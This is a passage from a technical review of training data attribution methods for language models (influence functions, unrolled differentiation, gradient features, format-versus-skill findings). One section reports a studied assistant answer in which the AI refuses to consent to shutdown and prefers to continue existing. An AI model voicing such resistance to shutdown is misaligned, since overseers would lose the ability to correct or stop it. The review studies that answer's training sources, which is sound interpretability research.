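EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than the plain product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature. The same pattern held for a language model with 810 million weights and five queries, although there the PBRF could only be approximated, using many optimisation steps. The curvature also affected the search results: the top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the plain product had no noticeable connection to it.

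These tests support EK-FAC as a replacement for LiSSA, but they used models with far fewer than 52 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues also tested the split into two blocks on a model with 810 million weights, and it slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC. The accuracy of the scores for the largest model is therefore partly extrapolated from smaller models.

### What they left out

The calculation covered only the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a language model's weights. Grosse and colleagues treated the attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, as fixed, and they acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they may have missed more influential sequences.

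The influence scores also leave out fine-tuning. Many of the queries came from conversations with an AI assistant, but the scores were computed for smaller models that had only been pretrained. They can therefore help explain how a model became able to give a kind of response, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

Fine-tuning adds a problem that more computation alone doesn't solve. A fine-tuned model has far more weights than it needs to fit the new data, so the path training took determines which of many equally good settings it ends up with. An influence function uses only the final weights, so it doesn't account for that path.

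### Approximating the training run

Trajectory-based attribution follows an example's effect through the steps of training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that this method does not require the model to have converged. It can also distinguish examples seen early in training from those seen late. The simplest version, unrolled differentiation, works backwards through every step and needs the weights from each one. For a model with 7 billion weights and 100,000 training steps, those weights take up 1.4 petabytes.

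Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay the same within each. The effect of an example then has a simple formula. With a learning rate η and K steps in the segment, a direction with curvature σ multiplies the example's average gradient by

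(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

In steep directions this is close to 1/σ, the same as in an influence function. In flat directions it is close to ηK, because a limited number of steps can move the weights only a limited distance. If η is 0.1 and K is 100, a curvature of 4 gives 0.25, and a curvature of 0.001 gives 9.95, where an undamped influence function would give 1,000. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK), here 0.1, gives nearly the same results, 0.24 and 9.90. Damping can therefore approximate the effect of limited training, and an ordinary influence function with this damping is roughly SOURCE with a single segment.

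Later segments can erase the effect of earlier ones. Each segment multiplies the existing effect by e^(−ηKσ). In this example, that factor is practically zero for a curvature of 4 and 0.99 for a curvature of 0.001, so a training example's effect soon disappears in directions of high curvature but persists in directions of low curvature.

Bae and colleagues used three segments and six saved copies of the model. They computed gradients and EK-FAC matrices for each copy, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. They tested it with the linear datamodeling score. For this test, they retrained the model many times, each time without a random subset of the training data, and compared the actual changes in its behaviour with the sums of the removed examples' scores. The result is a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better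 than chance.

When scores came from a single training run, SOURCE consistently beat EK-FAC influence functions and the other methods tested. Its advantage was clearest for models trained for only three passes over the data and for models trained on one dataset and then another. But the largest model had 120 million weights, so the tests don't show how well the assumption of constant curvature holds in a model with billions.

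### Differentiating the run exactly

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight in the training loss, through the entire training run and without approximating the curvature. The method starts at the final weights and moves back one step at a time, adding up how much each example in that step's batch contributed. It saves only a small number of states, which grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and repeats parts of the training to recover the rest. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

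MAGIC also has a narrower target. It predicts what one particular training run would have produced with different data, with the starting weights, the data order and all other sources of chance held fixed. The comparison therefore excludes the random variation between runs that makes the leave-one-out effect so noisy.

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned adapters for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, and removed random subsets of 1% of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC predicted the effects accurately, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, did no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EK-FAC and TRAK, because neither is designed to predict the result of one specific run. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the removed share grew towards 20%, because a straight-line estimate is less accurate for larger changes.

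Each query takes as much computation as three to five training runs, so 500 queries would take the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this by passing weighted combinations of queries backwards through training and estimating the individual scores from the results. They fine-tuned a language model with 92 million weights on 2,048 short passages. For 500 queries, MAGIC scored 0.995 with 500 backward passes. Their best method used fewer passes but was much less accurate, scoring 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

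### When an exact derivative predicts badly

MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative wildly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves the data from those steps without scores.

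In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million weights from scratch for 30,518 steps on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then computed the derivative back through the complete run. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the full run, while the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but they still weren't useful: their linear datamodeling scores were only 0.17 and 0.22 for two random seeds.

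Short stretches of training gave much better results. For a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues tested four windows of 100 steps and got scores of 0.86 to 0.99. But the rankings of individual passages held only for the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. So a passage's score, even if accurate, may explain why one model turned out as it did without showing that the passage would matter if someone trained the model again.

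Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, sort the errors of such methods into three groups:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one.
- Algorithm errors come from mathematical shortcuts, mainly the straight-line approximation.
- System errors come from rounding and from chips that do not give exactly the same result each time.

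The largest configuration error is assuming the wrong optimiser. Many trajectory formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most current models with AdamW, which scales each step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Leaving out an example therefore changes the size of later steps as well as the step in which the example appeared.

Deng and colleagues derived a formula that takes this into account. They checked it by leaving an example out of a single step and repeating the rest of training exactly. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

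In a small network analysed in detail, most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps, which is consistent with the failure over full runs in *MathaMAGICal*. It may also explain why MAGIC did so well on Gemma-2B, since fine-tuning is usually short and starts from a trained model.

### Training on the query

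DABGO, the method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measures how training on the query changes the loss on each training passage, instead of how training on the passage changes the loss on the query. It trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make the query more likely and another for ten steps to make it less likely. A passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

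This is closer to an influence function than it may seem. Each step moves the weights by a small multiple c of F⁻¹∇L(q, θ), where F is an estimate of the curvature. If θ₊ are the weights after a step away from the query and θ₋ those after a step towards it, then for a passage z

L(z, θ₊) − L(z, θ₋) ≈ 2c ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ)

Apart from the constant, the right side is the influence formula with F in place of the Hessian. DABGO's F has one number per weight and ignores all curvature between different weights, so it is cruder than EK-FAC. The absolute value discards the sign, so the score doesn't show whether a passage made the query more or less likely.

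DABGO needs no training gradients, only the loss on each passage under the two copies. This saves a modest amount of compute, because computing a gradient takes roughly as much compute as three loss calculations, and DABGO needs two. Each query also needs its own pair of copies and its own pass over the data, whereas query batching shares one pass among many queries.

Berdoz and colleagues tested their method, DABGO, on two GPT-2-style models that they trained from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on literature. They trained the model for one step on the passages that scored highest for a query, then measured how much the query's probability changed. With the top three Wikipedia passages, the average change was 101%, compared with 83% when they used only the steps away from the query and 23% when they used only the steps towards it. With just the top passage, a simple word-matching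 search produced a larger change than DABGO, 159% against 134%.

Retraining the literature model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each of four queries raised the loss on those queries more than retraining without the passages chosen by other methods. This is direct evidence that the passages mattered, but only for four queries and a corpus of 2 million tokens.

### The methods compared

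All but two of the methods in the table also need a gradient for every training example they score. DABGO uses losses instead, and MAGIC's backward pass produces the scores for all examples at once.

| Method | What it approximates | What it needs in storage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | The inverse-Hessian-vector product at the final weights | A few vectors as long as the list of weights | Often thousands of steps per query |
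| K-FAC | The same, with factored curvature for each layer | Two matrices per layer | One fit per model, then matrix multiplications for each query |
| EK-FAC | The same, with a separate curvature for each direction | Two matrices per layer and one number per weight | Slightly more than K-FAC |
| DataInf | The same, for adapter weights only | Gradients of the adapter | A direct formula with no iteration |
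| SOURCE | The average effect of an example over training | Several saved models (six in the tests), with EK-FAC matrices for each | About six times EK-FAC |
| MAGIC | The effect of an example in one exact training run | A few saved states and a record of the run | Three to five training runs per query |
| DABGO | The effect of training on the query | Two altered models and one number per weight | Twenty training steps and two passes over the data per query |

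Researchers can now run these methods with existing libraries. Lee and colleagues ran MAGIC with an open-source library called Bergson. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents another library and uses it to run several gradient-based methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four H200 chips. Each of those runs scored only 512 training sequences, and searching a full pretraining corpus would still take much more computation.

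## What does it mean to use gradients as features, and what do they record?

Several of the methods in the last section spend much of their computation on the Hessian. A cheaper option is to leave it out. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, turns the influence formula into

(1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

Apart from the constant 1/n, this is the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the dot product is positive, a small training step on the example would also lower the loss on the query.

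The formula now treats the example and the query in the same way, so each gradient can describe its text on its own. A gradient feature is a gradient used as a vector that describes an example, usually after compression. A developer can compute the features of a whole training set once, store them, and later search for the ones that best match a query's. Each new query needs only one new gradient and many quick multiplications.

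Leaving out the curvature can change how training examples rank. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (10, 0) gets a dot product of 10, and one with gradient (0, 2) gets 2. Dividing each gradient entry by its curvature first gives 0.1 and 2, which reverses the order. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of influence functions on small language models, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

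### Adding up training steps

The same dot product also follows from an argument that does not require training to have reached a minimum. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn, which starts from a single training step. A step of plain gradient descent on example z, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇L(z, θ). The loss on the query then falls by approximately

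L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁) ≈ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)

The total contribution of z is the sum of these amounts over every step that used z. If each step uses a single example, the exact contributions of all examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training. For batches of b examples, the formula divides each contribution by b.

Following every step would mean repeating the whole training run, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

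TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θᵢ)

On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the single-step approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. One checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

Garima and colleagues also gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of small colour photographs and ranked the photographs by self-influence. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for an influence function. Both methods used only the network's last layer, so the comparison is weak evidence about influence functions that cover the whole network.

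TracIn measures what an example contributed during training, so it credits near-duplicate examples, which leave-one-out scoring misses. But unlike an influence function, it does not account for how later training steps change an earlier contribution.

The regression from earlier sections shows the difference. With θ at its minimum of 1.333, the query at x = 2 has a gradient of 2.667, and the three training points have gradients of 0.667, 2.667 and −3.333. If training continues with a learning rate of 0.1 and all three points in each batch, every step adds 0.06, 0.24 and −0.30 to their scores. These amounts sum to zero, as they should, because the query's loss is no longer changing. But after ten steps, the third point's score is −2.96 and still growing in magnitude, although removing that point would change the query's loss by only −0.444.

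### Why random projection works

Full gradients take up too much space to store for every example. Random projection shortens a gradient by multiplying it by a matrix P of random numbers, which has one row for each entry of the shorter vector. The dot product of two shortened gradients is almost the same as that of the full gradients.

For example, the vectors a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. If a row of P consists of two random signs and both are plus, it maps a to 1 + 2 = 3 and b to 3 + 1 = 4, whose product is 12. If the signs are plus and minus, it maps a to 1 − 2 = −1 and b to 3 − 1 = 2, whose product is −2. The other two sign combinations give the same two products, so the average is (12 − 2)/2 = 5, the original dot product.

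This works for vectors of any length. Multiplying the two projected numbers adds up every entry of a times every entry of b, with each product multiplied by two random signs. When the two entries are in the same position, the signs are the same and multiply to 1. Otherwise the signs are equally likely to multiply to 1 or −1, so those terms average to zero.

A single row gives a noisy estimate, but averaging over k rows shrinks the error. For two vectors of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, regardless of how many weights the model has. That is 0.011 for 8,192 rows and 0.004 for 65,536. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the number of rows needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

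An error of 0.01 hardly matters when two gradients are clearly similar, but it can reorder millions of examples with scores close to zero, so longer vectors still help. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used vectors of 65,536 entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Their results were still improving at that length, but they had run into memory limits, since the features for 365 million passages already took up 87 terabytes.

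Random projection produces training features that can be reused for any later query. Grosse and colleagues instead compressed the query gradients to rank 32, so the training gradients must be recomputed for later queries.

### TRAK: a linear model of the network

The features can also include a correction for curvature. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the trained network with a model that is linear in its weights:

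f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ̂) + ∇f(z; θ̂)ᵀ (θ − θ̂)

Here f is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The usual loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. In effect, the network becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of text.

Statisticians already have a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. TRAK applies a simplified version of it to the projected gradients, φ(z) = P∇f(z; θ̂):

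TRAK(zᵢ, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)

Each row of the matrix Φ holds the features of one training example. ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert, because it has only as many rows and columns as each compressed vector has entries. The last factor reduces the scores of examples that the model already predicts well. Park and colleagues point out that the same formula follows from an influence function with the Gauss–Newton Hessian.

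TRAK averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of chance in training. It then sets small scores to zero. On image classifiers and a small language model, it predicted the effects of removing training data about as well as methods that train thousands of models, while using less than a hundredth of the computation on average. For large language models, checkpoints from a single training run can replace the separate models.

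### LESS: choosing data for fine-tuning

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient features to choose fine-tuning data for a task, given only a handful of examples of that task. It first fine-tunes an adapter on a random 5% of the available data for four passes and saves a checkpoint after each pass. It then computes the adapter's gradients for every candidate example and projects each one to 8,192 entries.

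LESS also takes the optimiser into account. It describes each candidate by the step that Adam, the optimiser used for the fine-tuning, would take:

Γ(z, θ) = m / √(v + ε)

where m is a running average of gradients, v is a running average of their squares, both updated with the gradient of z, and ε is a small constant. The score is

LESS(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(q, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

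Xia and colleagues selected the top-scoring 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of three tests:

- MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- TyDiQA, which has questions about a given passage in nine languages
- BBH, a set of difficult tasks that the model answers with step-by-step reasoning

Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher after training on the selected 5% of the data than after training on a random 5%. Across three models and three tests, training on the selected 5% gave a higher score than training on the full dataset in five of nine cases.

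The initial fine-tuning was essential. When Xia and colleagues computed the features from Llama-2-7B without it, the selected data led to an average score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the full method. The correction for Adam made less difference. When the initial fine-tuning used all the data, the correction raised the average from 49.7 to 50.5, although the TyDiQA score was slightly higher without the correction.

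### TrackStar: rescaling by common directions

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, searches a pretraining corpus. It computes each feature in three steps:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V)

First, it divides each gradient entry by √V, the entry's typical size, so that a few weights with unusually large gradients do not dominate. The training optimiser has already estimated V. Next, P compresses the result. Finally, R^(−1/2) shrinks the directions in which many gradients are large. R is the autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients, which is the sum of each compressed gradient multiplied by its own transpose, like ΦᵀΦ in TRAK. The score is the cosine of G(z) and G(q).

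Each feature includes a factor of R^(−1/2), so the dot product of two features contains R⁻¹, which has the same role as the inverse Hessian. Because the stored vectors already include this curvature correction, a search needs only dot products.

When R was computed from training passages alone, the top results for factual questions often matched only the wording of the question template. Chang and colleagues therefore computed a second matrix from the questions and gave it a weight of 90% or 99% in R. This shrinks whatever the questions have in common, such as their template, and leaves more of what is specific to each fact. The need for this step was an early sign that gradients record a lot about a text's form.

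### What normalisation fixes and what it distorts

LESS and TrackStar both use cosines because the size of a gradient depends on the length of the text. Suppose the token gradients are unrelated and each has size 1. If the loss is summed over tokens, a text of 100 tokens has a gradient of size 10, and a text of 4 tokens has one of size 2. If the loss is averaged, the sizes are 0.1 and 0.5. Plain dot products therefore favour long texts when the loss is summed and short texts when it is averaged.

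LESS averages the loss over the answer's tokens. The table shows the results when Xia and colleagues selected data for Llama-2-7B with dot products instead of cosines. Each cell gives the model's score after training and, in brackets, the average length of the selected data in tokens.

| Test | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
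| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting examples by dot product yielded very short ones for every test, and on two of the three tests the model did worse than with random data. Selecting by cosine yielded long examples for BBH, where the model has to write out its reasoning.

TrackStar adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, so it has the opposite problem. Without normalisation, it often returned long, irrelevant passages. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation by training the finished model for one step on each of the top ten passages for a question and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average rise was 0.04 percentage points for passages chosen by dot product, 1.95 for those chosen by cosine, and 2.11 for cosine with R added.

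But normalisation can overcorrect for very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for factual queries and found that 22% had no finite verb. One was "Buenos Aires, October 23." The gradient of a text this short points almost entirely in the direction of the city's name, whereas the other words in a long sentence would dilute the name's contribution. Dividing by the gradient's length removes the only thing that would have kept the short text's score low.

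After normalisation, an example that the model already predicts almost perfectly can have as high a cosine as any other, even though it has almost no influence. Cosines are therefore useful for finding examples that would push the model in the right direction, but less suitable for estimating how much the model would differ if an example had been missing from training.

### Copying the rankings with a text encoder

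Compressed features still require computing a gradient once for every training example. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, avoid most of this work by training a text encoder, a small model that turns a text into a vector, to reproduce the gradient-based rankings.

They first compute adapter gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, project them, and take the cosine of every pair. The encoder then learns to produce vectors whose cosines match these. One part of its loss measures how well the two sets of cosines correlate overall, and another gives extra weight to the highest-scoring examples for each query. After training, scoring a new example requires only one run of the encoder and no gradients from the large model.

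Influcoder used an encoder with 68 million weights to score examples for a target model with 4 billion, and was 35 times faster than LoGra, another method based on projected gradients. It was 18 times faster than LoGra run on a smaller model with 1.7 billion weights. Including setup, Influcoder took less total time than LoGra on the smaller model after about 25,000 examples.

In one test, each method had to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000. Influcoder scored 0.646 and LESS scored 0.659 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Influcoder took about 6 minutes including setup, and LESS took 80. Influcoder's encoder scored 0.544 without this training, so much of the result came from ordinary similarity between texts.

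Kachler and colleagues report that accuracy drops significantly on kinds of data the encoder did not see in training. Their main test of ranking quality is also fairly lenient, because it averages each example's influence over 800 queries. An encoder could do well on this test by learning which examples tend to score highly in general, without learning which examples suit which queries. The encoder also learns to copy gradient cosines, so it reproduces their errors.

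### Reasoning skill or answer format?

Xia and colleagues say that their method, LESS, "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that use the reasoning skills a task requires. Their evidence is a small set of hand-picked cases. In the main case, the target is a question in Bengali about a given passage. A word-matching search and a comparison of the model's hidden states both selected Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, one filling in a missing word and the other classifying hate speech. LESS selected an English question about a passage on quantum computers.

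This shows that gradients can match examples across languages, but not that they match reasoning, because the two examples also look alike. Each has a passage followed by a question whose answer is a year. Xia and colleagues note that LESS selected most of its data for MMLU from a collection called FLAN V2, which they find intuitive because MMLU is mostly multiple choice.

Skill and format are hard to separate in ordinary data, because tests of the same skill often use the same format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated them by rewriting the same questions in different formats. They used five sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of computer code. They put each set into seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

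- a yes-or-no judgement, answered with True/False or Yes/No
- a choice between four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- an answer written in JSON, a format for structured data

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and projected it to 16,384 entries. They left out the weights tied to particular vocabulary words, so that two answers would not look similar merely because they shared a word. Then they averaged the cosines between all pairs of examples from two datasets.

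Gradients of individual examples are noisy, which pulls these averages towards zero. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues divided the average cosine between two datasets by √(c_A × c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. For instance, if the cosines average 0.2 within each dataset and 0.08 between them, the corrected value is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

Across eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights, the gradients of datasets with different questions but the same class of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. The cosine was about 0 for datasets with the same questions in different classes of format, no higher than for datasets that shared neither. So a mathematics question with a lettered answer had a gradient similar to that of a history question with a lettered answer, but unrelated to that of the same mathematics question in true-or-false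 form. Gradients also aligned more strongly by format than by question at every stage of training that Kim and colleagues checked, from early pretraining to the finished assistant.

The result is clear for these datasets, but they are a hard test for the claim about reasoning. Most answers are a single letter, number or word, so the text that produces the gradient contains little except format. None of the seven formats requires a worked solution, where the reasoning would be part of the answer. Gradients from longer answers might record more about the skill.

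Kim and colleagues also looked at the LESS selections that Xia and colleagues had published. For each test, examples in the test's own format were more common in the selection than in the full pool. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common for MMLU, step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TyDiQA.

For MMLU, the increase in multiple-choice answers was small in absolute terms, from 0.9% of the pool to about 3% of the selection. The share of long free-form answers changed more, falling from 68% to about 14%. LESS therefore seems to have selected for short, constrained answers more than for multiple-choice answers in particular. The labels are approximate, since they come from simple rules that agreed with a human on 27 of 30 examples.

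Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on data in the right format often improves test scores. They dispute the explanation for LESS's gains but not the gains themselves. If the gains depend on format, they may disappear when the useful examples are in a different format from the test. Kim and colleagues tested only English question-answering sets, with JSON as the only structured format. They also studied only fine-tuning examples, so their result does not directly apply to the influence of pretraining documents, where earlier work found more abstract connections.

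### Twelve methods compared

If gradients mostly recorded surface wording, a simple word search should give similar results. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families:

- four based on gradients: plain, normalised, adjusted for Adam and adjusted for curvature
- three based on the model's internal states, including its attention patterns
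- two based on separate text-embedding models
- three based on overlapping words

The researchers fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion weights on each of five datasets, then applied every method to 1,000 documents per model and dataset. Agreement between the families of methods was low, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. This pattern held across model sizes and developers.

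They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. When the methods came from different families, accuracy exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings.

This test is somewhat lenient because it fits a separate positive or negative weight for each query. A method that ranks documents in exactly the reverse order therefore does as well as one that ranks them in the same order. This may explain why plain and curvature-adjusted gradients predicted each other's choices well even though the correlation between their rankings was negligible. Their rankings could have agreed for some queries and been reversed for others.

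Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of selected examples by hand. For mathematics and code, the gradient neighbours often had the same structure, such as a solution divided into subproblems or an answer containing only code. For factual questions, the neighbours more often had the same kind of answer, such as names of the same type. In some cases, refusals of unsafe requests appeared next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the two had no topic in common. These observations fit Kim and colleagues' finding that gradients reflect how a model has to answer more than what the question is about. They also suggest that "format" is too narrow a word for what gradients reflect, since dividing a problem into parts is arguably a skill as well as a layout.

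The comparison does not show which family is right, because Schoenegger and Roth did not measure the effect of removing any document. But it matters for anyone who uses a method that needs little compute to narrow down the candidates for one that needs more, as Grosse and colleagues did when they filtered training passages by shared words. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing both methods from the same family.

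## Do influence scores find the training data behind a behaviour?

Grosse and colleagues produced the first evidence from large language models in 2023. They read the training sequences that scored highest for a range of answers, many from an AI assistant, to see whether the model was copying particular passages or drawing on something more general. Later researchers have used stricter tests. Some checked whether the top-ranked examples contained what the model needed to learn, while others deleted those examples, retrained the model and looked for a change in behaviour.

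### Many small contributions

Grosse and colleagues found that no single training sequence mattered much to a typical answer. A score of 1 means that training on one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7. For the eight queries they plotted on their 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. If an answer has 50 tokens with an average loss of 1 each, one more copy of a sequence with a score of 0.1 would lower the total loss by 0.2%.

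The scores were still very uneven. On a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query, though that 1% was tens of thousands of sequences out of several million.

By contrast, when the query continued a famous passage, such as the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly the same text. The method can therefore detect copying, at least in obvious cases, and Grosse and colleagues found no clear copying in the assistant's ordinary answers.

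### Shared words and shared themes

In one query, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says that it would prefer to continue existing. On a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 sequences shared little with this answer except short strings of words. One was about Anglican bishops in newly independent America, and another about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". On the model with 52 billion weights, the top two sequences shared a theme with the query but few of its words. The first was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, learns that the crew has to leave, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

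Other queries showed the same change with model size. For an answer containing the phrase "race to the bottom", the small model's top sequence merely repeated the phrase, while the large model's was about designing goals for AI agents. Simple factual queries were an exception, because the top 100 sequences often contained the necessary information regardless of model size.

The most abstract matches came from the middle layers. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, the highest-scoring training sequences for the upper and lower layers mentioned the index by name, while the highest-scoring sequence for the middle layers was a general guide to economic indicators.

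Grosse and colleagues suggest that the assistant resisted shutdown because it was imitating stories and articles about AI rather than planning. They call this weak evidence, since a model that had learned to plan from many examples might have no single influential example.

All of this evidence depends on people reading passages and judging whether they are relevant. Grosse and colleagues also left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they did not know whether such scores were errors or real effects. The published examples may therefore look more sensible than the full rankings.

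### Reversed phrases

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential training sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote artificial training sequences about an invented country, Astrobia, and calculated each sequence's influence on the statement that its first president was Zorald Pfaff.

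Sequences that gave the office before the name had high scores, even when the wording differed. The score fell sharply when the name came first. The remaining influence came from the name alone, since deleting the rest of the sentence made no difference. Translation showed a similar pattern. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one training sequence had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

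One possible explanation, from Grosse and colleagues, is that a language model uses its lower layers to represent the words it has already read and its upper layers to work out the exact next word. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would therefore change how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers predict the office, but not how the upper layers predict Washington's name. This finding is about influence scores, and Grosse and colleagues accept that full training might connect the two directions in ways that the scores miss.

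### Procedures for reasoning, answers for facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of score to compare reasoning with recall. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple linear equations, and each model worked on two of the three tasks.

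For three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence answers to other questions of the same kind. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents. Individual documents also usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained.

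Ruis and colleagues then searched the top 500 documents for the answers to the questions. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. They almost never found the answers to the mathematical questions, even when those answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. They conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from documents that demonstrate them, instead of looking up stored solutions.

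The correlation between questions does not prove this by itself, because questions within a task share wording and layout as well as a procedure, and gradients depend strongly on the format of an answer. The content of the documents is better evidence. For most of the slope questions, several of the top 100 or so documents explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics.

Ruis and colleagues also checked that the scores could identify data that affected accuracy. They fine-tuned the smaller model on reasoning and reading tasks, removed the examples with the highest influence and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or examples chosen by plain gradient similarity. This supports the method, but it does not test the pretraining rankings behind their main conclusion.

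### A search with a known answer

Influence scores seem easier to test on facts, because one can check whether a passage states the fact. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to score every passage in the C4 corpus, without first filtering passages by their words. But according to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar was worse at finding passages that state a fact than BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results by matching words.

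One more training step on TrackStar's passages still made the correct answer more likely. Training on a passage can make a model more likely to give a fact that the passage doesn't state, so the two tests measure different things.

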